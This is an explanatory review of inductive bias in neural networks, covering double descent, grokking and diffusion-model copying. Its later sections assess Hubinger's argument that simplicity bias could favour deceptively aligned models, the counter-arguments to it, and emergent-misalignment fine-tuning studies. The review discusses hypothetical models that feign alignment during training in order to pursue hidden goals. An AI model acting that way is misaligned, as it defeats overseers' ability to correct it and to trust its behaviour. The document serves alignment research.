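Repeating examples helped until the models had almost memorised them. After that, the larger model's score stayed level and the smaller one's fell. This does not support the claim that training past zero training error leads to better solutions, although the decline could also come from the smaller number of examples. Much of the earlier gain came from learning to finish an answer. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one epoch and about 89% after 32. Kopiczko and colleagues do not explain why repetition helps.

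In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a single mathematics problem. Its score on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. The model was already solving the training problem almost every time before step 100, but its average score on six test sets rose by another 9.9 percentage points between steps 500 and 2,000. With a different training problem, the average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540.

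This resembles grokking, but Wang and colleagues distinguish the two because the gain came mainly from rewarding correct answers and did not depend on weight decay. The training data also keep changing, since the model generates 1,024 new answers at every step. Late in training, its reasoning on the training problem became unreadable multilingual text mixed with the correct calculation, while its answers to test problems stayed normal. So the model improved on new problems without finding a simpler solution to the training problem. When the model trained on 1,209 problems instead, its test scores began to fall before it could reliably solve all the training problems.

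### Image generators that copy their training data

Diffusion models are trained to predict the random noise added to images. To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove it in small steps.

Many functions fit a classifier's training labels, but only one function exactly minimizes a diffusion model's training loss averaged over all possible noise. Suppose each image is a single number, the training images are −1 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. For a noisy value of 0.5, the guess at the original image with the lowest average squared error on the training data is 0.96, very close to a training image. If real images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the best guess is 0.40. A model that minimizes the training loss exactly therefore generates copies of its training images, and no preference among perfect fits can prevent this.

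In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model learns to generate good images well before it starts copying its training data. They trained a network with 4 million weights on small greyscale photographs of faces. It generated good images after about 100,000 steps, regardless of how many photographs it was trained on. Copying began after about 300 steps per training photograph, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training photograph was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

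The delay before copying grew in proportion to the number of photographs even when every training step used all of them, so it was not simply due to larger training sets showing each photograph less often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to networks learning smooth functions first, since the function that reproduces the training images is very jagged. On this account, training for longer makes the learned function less smooth, contrary to the claim that longer training selects simpler models. Very large training sets can prevent copying altogether, because the network is then too small to represent the jagged function.

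In a follow-up study, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, found that these models do show double descent as they grow. They gave each photograph a fixed number of noisy copies, so that an exact fit was possible. The peak came approximately where

number of weights = photographs × noisy copies × pixels per photograph.

With 2,048 photographs of 1,024 pixels each and eight noisy copies of each photograph, the peak is at about 17 million weights. Ordinary training uses new noise every time, which amounts to thousands of noisy copies per photograph and moves the peak to far larger models.

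Beyond the peak, test loss fell again but stayed above its first minimum. The variance fell, as in regression, but the bias grew because larger models came closer to the function that copies the training images. Training still had an implicit bias, but towards the wrong function. With early stopping, test loss fell steadily as the models grew, although a separate measure of image quality still showed double descent.

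### Whether double descent matters in practice

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar describe double descent and grokking as edge cases that practitioners rarely encounter. They note that precautions usually prevent double descent, and they cite failed attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings. They conclude that explaining either one in isolation may be no more useful than solving a puzzle.

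The capacity estimate supports their argument for models that train mostly on fresh text, because these models remain far from the threshold. The argument is weaker for repeated text and fine-tuning, where models can approach or pass the threshold. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) also cites two 2025 studies that report grokking-like behaviour in language models. But the experiments on repeated text mostly show ordinary overfitting, which developers can limit with weight decay or by stopping training earlier.

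Jeffares and van der Schaar also warn against explanations that fit only the curve they were designed to explain. As a parody, they rounded the weights of some networks and counted the primes among them. The count tracked test performance in both a double descent experiment and a grokking experiment. A useful explanation should also predict something new. Morris and colleagues' capacity measure partly meets this standard, because they estimated it on random strings and it also indicated where double descent would begin on real text.

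Jeffares and van der Schaar still see value in studying these effects as tests of broader theories, since even a rare effect can refute a general rule. Double descent led Heckel and Yilmaz to give layers different step sizes, and grokking led other researchers to a more numerically stable loss. The experiments also need little enough computing power that researchers without large budgets can run them. Jeffares and van der Schaar acknowledge the objection that nobody can know in advance which theories will be useful, but reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one.

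## The argument from simplicity to deceptive models

One argument in AI safety starts from the claim that training selects the simplest model that fits the data. Evan Hubinger argues that, on hard enough tasks, the simplest model may be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training only to serve a goal of its own. An honest model would behave the same way in training, so both would fit the data equally well, and the inductive bias would determine which one training produces.

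### The steps of the argument

Hubinger made the argument in two blog posts of December 2019, *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"* and *Inductive biases stick around*, and extended it in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* It has five steps:

1. Past the interpolation threshold, many models fit the training data. Test error keeps falling there, so the inductive bias must be picking out good ones.
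2. The inductive bias favours simple models.
3. A model that searches for actions that achieve a goal is simple, because one search procedure replaces many separate rules.
4. Larger models can be simpler than smaller ones, so the preference for goal-directed search doesn't fade as models grow.
5. Among goal-directed models that do perfectly in training, the deceptive ones can have the simplest goals.

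Double descent is direct evidence only that the inductive bias matters. It supports the claims about simplicity only if better predictions are a sign of simpler models. It is not evidence about whether simple models pursue goals or which goals are simplest. In 2019 Hubinger supported the step to deception with theoretical arguments about the shortest programs and the smallest circuits that perform a task, while the talk compares the goals themselves.

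### What double descent supports

Hubinger wrote the second post partly to correct what he calls a myth, that simplicity will stop mattering as models become more powerful. In Bayesian statistics, the prior matters less as data accumulate, so inductive biases might seem negligible for models trained on vast data sets. Hubinger answered that past the interpolation threshold, all further improvement comes from the inductive bias. One commenter pointed out that these claims concern different changes: adding data to a model of fixed size weakens the influence of the inductive bias, while enlarging the model on fixed data strengthens it.

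Large language models usually train on far more text than they could fit exactly, so the argument from double descent doesn't apply to most of their training. It is more relevant to fine-tuning, which can reach an exact fit.

Rohin Shah doubts that double descent occurs in most realistic settings. His doubt weakens the evidence from double descent but doesn't refute the argument, because an inductive bias can favour one model over another even when test error has no peak. In an example from the talk, a network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, so it could classify them perfectly by either colour or shape. When the experimenter swaps the colours, the network classifies by colour.

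Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe a theory in which simplicity matters even when the simpler model fits worse. For a Bayesian learner with n examples, each solution has an approximate cost of

n × loss + λ · ln n,

where λ measures the solution's complexity and is lower for solutions in broad, flat regions of weight space. The learner favours the solution with the lower cost. Suppose the intended solution has a loss of 0.100 and λ = 50, and a simpler, unwanted one has a loss of 0.101 and λ = 20. With 10,000 examples the costs are 1,461 and 1,194, so the learner favours the unwanted solution. With a million examples they are 100,691 and 101,276, and it favours the intended one.

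More data helps here only because the intended solution has the lower loss. If the losses were equal, as they would be for a deceptive model that behaves perfectly in training, the simpler solution would always have an advantage, which would grow with ln n. The theory covers Bayesian learners, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent need not find the weights with the highest posterior probability.

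Double descent is weaker evidence that the inductive bias favours simplicity. Hubinger reasoned that if two models fit equally well and one generalises better, then by Occam's razor it must be simpler. This assumes a link between simplicity and good predictions, which the evidence would have to establish. One reply started instead from the premise that larger models are more complex, and concluded that something strange must be happening in double descent. Hubinger also doubted that larger networks have shorter descriptions in the strict sense, because their weights contain a lot of noise, and suspected only that their "essential complexity" is lower.

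### Smooth functions and short programs

A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* objected that a preference for smooth functions is not a preference for short descriptions. Smoothness and description length can be changed separately, for example by penalising the norm to make a model smoother or rounding its weights to shorten its description.

The claim that goal-directed search is simple means that it has a short description. If gradient descent favours smooth functions, there is no obvious reason for it to find a search procedure, even though smooth functions also tend to have short descriptions. As the commenter wrote, cats and dogs are both mammals, but seeing a cat doesn't make it likely that you have seen a dog.

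This is a serious gap in the argument, because the most direct evidence of a preference for short descriptions comes from the small seven-input networks, whose functions are far simpler than goal-directed search.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that neural networks' preference for smooth functions is evidence against deception. The outputs of a smooth function change little when its inputs change, whereas a deceptive model would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that deception could succeed. Belrose and Pope also argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to carry out. But language models reverse an answer when a user inserts the word "not", so a preference for smoothness can't rule out sharp changes in behaviour.

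Another commenter questioned whether search is a short program for a neural network. On a computer, search is compact because a few lines of code run many times. In a basic network, each weight acts only once per prediction, so every round of the search needs its own weights, and gradient descent has to learn each round separately. Transformers reuse their weights on every token, but in parallel, so one round can't build on the result of another. The objection is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because each token they generate becomes part of the input for the next.

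### Whether the path of training matters

In his talk, Hubinger considers two accounts of how training arrives at a model. Under low path dependence, similar training runs all end at essentially the same model, the simplest one that fits, regardless of what happens early in training. Under high path dependence, runs on the same data can end at models that behave differently on new inputs, depending on which changes to the model come first and how much each one improves performance.

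Hubinger cited two pieces of evidence for high path dependence. When researchers fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT on the same data, some pairs generalised almost identically and others very differently. In reinforcement learning, one run may learn a task while another with the same set-up learns almost nothing. As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cited grokking, where networks eventually find the exact rule, and the similarity between trained networks and random ones that fit the data. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both accounts plausible.

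Both pieces of evidence for low path dependence have exceptions. Networks that had already learned modular addition needed about half as much data to keep the rule as new networks needed to find it, so their history mattered. Trained and random networks agreed much less when a fifth of the labels were wrong. Even in linear models, the influence of the starting weights fades in separable classification but persists in regression with squared loss.

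The talk makes a separate case for deception under each account. Both cases assume training so varied that a model can succeed only by fully understanding what its trainers want. Under high path dependence, a model first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand edge learned to go right. Hubinger expects a capable model to understand the intended goal and realize that it is in training before these substitutes become accurate.

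Gradient descent can then improve performance in two ways. It can tie the model's actions to its understanding of the intended goal, but it has to specify that link exactly, and every small error lowers performance. Or it can turn the substitutes into long-term goals, which gives the model a reason to do what its trainers want for now so that it can pursue those goals later. Hubinger considers the second path shorter. His argument depends on a judgement about which change is easier for gradient descent and doesn't use simplicity, so double descent doesn't support it.

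### Why a deceptive goal could be simpler

For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger compares models by the length of the code needed to describe them. He divides a model into its knowledge of the world, its search procedure and its objective. Every successful model needs roughly the same knowledge and search procedure, so only the objectives differ in length. The table gives invented lengths for three kinds of model.

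| Model | What its objective has to specify | Example length |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The whole intended goal | 500 bits |
| Corrigibly aligned | How to find out what the trainers want | 100 bits |
| Deceptive | Any long-term goal | 20 bits |

If a model's probability halves with each additional bit, the deceptive model in the table is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, times as likely as the corrigibly aligned one. The two aligned objectives grow longer as the intended goal becomes more complicated, while the deceptive one doesn't.

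One disadvantage of deception, according to Hubinger, is that a deceptive model has to work out, whenever it acts, that cooperating will serve its own goal. This takes more computation, so a preference for fast models would make deception less likely. The deceptive model's advantage in length also depends on the intended goal being complicated. Hubinger thinks deception is less likely to arise from pure text prediction, whose goal is simple, than from later training to win human approval.

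Belrose and Pope reject the division of a network into parts. Networks trained as a whole for one task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts, so they see no reason to expect a separate component that holds the goal. In their view, a network learns many habits that apply in different situations, and a goal is how people describe the resulting behaviour.

The calculation is fragile even if the division is correct. In the table, the deceptive model loses its advantage over the corrigibly aligned one if the ability to plan a deception takes 80 bits of description beyond the abilities the two models share. Hubinger assumes that this reasoning takes computation but no extra description, and double descent can't show whether that is true.

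### The dispute over counting

The talk uses the number of models of each kind as a first approximation to simplicity. There is essentially one way to have exactly the intended goal, but a deceptive model can have almost any long-term goal, so there are far more deceptive models. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10 to the power of 430 million functions fit the training problems. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on other problems, yet the network generalised. Researchers have trained networks that fit their data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new examples, so a lack of bad solutions can't explain why this one generalised.

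Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possible outcomes are equally likely unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The principle gives contradictory answers depending on how one lists the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a blog post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than the triangle's side depends on how one chooses the line:

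- With two random points on the circle as its ends, the probability is 1/3.
- With its midpoint at a random distance along a random radius, it is 1/2.
- With its midpoint anywhere inside the circle with equal probability, it is 1/4.

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope counted functions in their parody, while a valid argument requires counting the programs or weight settings that produce them. Suppose every program is 100 bits long, and the computer ignores any bits after the program's end. A rule that takes 20 bits leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ programs compute it. Memorising the training answers takes 60 bits, and specifying arbitrary answers to the other questions takes another 30, so there are 2³⁰ memorising functions. Each leaves only 10 bits free, so 2¹⁰ programs compute it, which makes 2⁴⁰ programs in total. The memorising functions outnumber the rule by about a billion to one, but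 a random program that fits the training data is about a trillion times as likely to compute the rule as to compute any of them.

This answers the parody, because it predicts generalisation. It also turns the counting argument into an argument about description length. Steven Byrnes, replying to a later review of Belrose and Pope's essay, explained how the count can still favour deception. The bits that describe an honest model's goal must take particular values, whereas those that describe a deceptive model's goal can be random, since almost any goal gives it a reason to cooperate. The bits that let a deceptive model plan and deceive must also take particular values, but Byrnes argued that a sufficiently powerful AI would have those abilities anyway.

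Belrose objected that random programs have little in common with neural network training. Hubinger agreed that they are a poor model of training, but said that the correction to the parody didn't depend on them. Belrose then proposed using the Gaussian process, the formula for infinitely wide random networks. Hubinger welcomed the idea but warned that it is hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. Neither offered a calculation that connects them. The correction therefore shows that a counting argument can be consistent with generalisation, but not that such an argument favours deception in real networks.

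The reviewer also cited the CoinRun agent. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin, as intended, rather than learn some bizarre rule that also fitted those episodes. Byrnes replied that the agent was incapable of deception, so its behaviour is little evidence about models that are capable of it.

The dispute over what to count continued in replies to the 2026 post. One commenter argued that friendly goals make up a tiny share of any space of goals not specially designed to include them. The post's author replied that perhaps hardly any of the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times. We can infer little from the share of possibilities without knowing the selection process. Unlike Belrose and Pope, however,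 the author accepted that counting provides some evidence.

### How much a simpler goal saves

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith estimates the size of the advantage. He measures simplicity by the number of weights a model uses to encode its algorithm, which avoids the choice of a programming language. He also warns against calling a model simple merely because it is probable, since simplicity then can't explain why training selects it.

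Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights. A deceptive model whose goal needed only one weight would save at most a millionth of the model's capacity.

Even this estimate is too high, because a deceptive model also has to understand honesty in order to imitate it. The only saving is the difference between the number of weights needed to direct behaviour towards one known concept and the number needed for another. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), a 50-bit label can identify any of them. At one weight per bit, the simplest goal needs at most about 50 fewer weights than an average one, which is one twenty-billionth of the model.

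Whether 50 weights is a small saving depends on why training favours simplicity. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm frees weights for other uses. If so, 50 spare weights in a trillion would hardly matter. But if training picks models in proportion to their probability under random weights, and that probability halves with each extra bit, a saving of 50 bits makes a model about 10¹⁵ times as likely. The comparison between trained and random networks is some evidence for this second reason, but it covers how small networks label images and can't show that training is sensitive to 50 bits in a trillion weights.

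Carlsmith also notes that if training strongly favours simple goals and the path training takes doesn't matter, it should produce a model with the simplest possible long-term goal, even one unrelated to its training. A model trained to collect gold coins would end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of this odd prediction. One could reply that concepts important in training become simpler for the model to use, but that would also make the intended goal simpler.

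A strong bias toward simple goals can also remove the motive for deception. A model might cooperate during training to protect its goal from change, but cooperation doesn't protect the goal if training keeps simplifying it. Hubinger answers that a model might still cooperate because it could be the model that the inductive bias favours. Carlsmith doubts that a model would cooperate for this reason if it can tell that its goal isn't the simplest. He thinks that deceptive models probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

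### Narrow and general solutions in language models

Fine-tuning experiments show which of two solutions a real language model learns when both fit the training data. Fine-tuning on harmful examples from one subject can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of off-topic prompts after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. A model that gave bad advice only on the training subject would also fit the training data, so the data alone don't explain the wider change.

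In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They then tried to confine the bad advice to medicine by adding good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. Reducing the bad advice to a twelfth of the data prevented this, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

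They succeeded by penalising changes on other subjects directly:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + c × KL divergence on other subjects.

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities are from the original model's. With a large enough c, the model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers to the general ones. With a smaller c, it could also appear to have learned only the narrow behaviour, but scaling up the fine-tuned weights brought back the general misalignment.

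Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three versions of the experiment. Two trained small sets of additional weights, and one trained a single list of numbers to add to the activations in one layer. They measured three things:

- **Norm and loss.** They rescaled each solution and recorded its loss on the medical data. The general solution reached a lower loss, usually at a smaller norm.
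- **Resistance to noise.** They mixed in random changes perpendicular to the learned weights. The narrow solution's loss rose faster.
- **Stability in training.** They removed the KL penalty from the narrow solution and continued training. It turned into the general one.

In reply to a comment, one of the researchers offered a hypothesis they had not yet tested for why the general solution fits better. A narrow model has to classify questions as medical or non-medical, and the loss heavily penalises rare mistakes. Suppose a general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6, for a loss of 0.74 bits. A narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.7 on 95% of medical questions, but misclassifies the other 5% as non-medical and gives it 0.001. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.67, but so is its loss, at 0.99 bits.

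These results support the idea that training favors solutions that reach a low loss with a small norm, like the efficient circuits in grokking. They don't show which solution training finds when several fit equally well, because the general solution had a lower loss, which alone could explain why training returned to it. The general solution also wasn't deceptive, since the model gave its harmful answers openly.

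The fine-tuning results bear on Carlsmith's question about how much complexity a model adds by using a concept it already has. A general tendency to misbehave was easier to learn than a restricted one, presumably because earlier training had already linked many kinds of bad behaviour. So what is simple for a model to learn in fine-tuning depends on what it has learned before, and a description-length comparison that ignores this could give the wrong answer.

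Models can also learn the narrow solution without a penalty. When Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained for many epochs on very few distinct examples (about four in the smallest version with additional weights), the model sometimes learned only the narrow behaviour, though it gave bad advice much less often. Networks trained on modular addition also memorised answers instead of using the general rule when the training set was small enough.

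Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether the path of training matters. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varying the step size in several patterns. No run was meaningfully better aligned than another with a similar or higher training loss. Across most of their models and data sets, lower training loss went with more misalignment on other subjects. These results fit low path dependence, but the runs they compared all started from the same pre-trained model and differed only in step size. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues that used measures of efficiency and stability and again found the general solution easier to learn.

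The general solution may be less robust than these comparisons suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depends heavily on minor features of the training data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to remove it almost at once, largely because the responses differed in length. When lengths were matched, models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that measured misalignment can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that it is still an open question why the generalisation is so broad.
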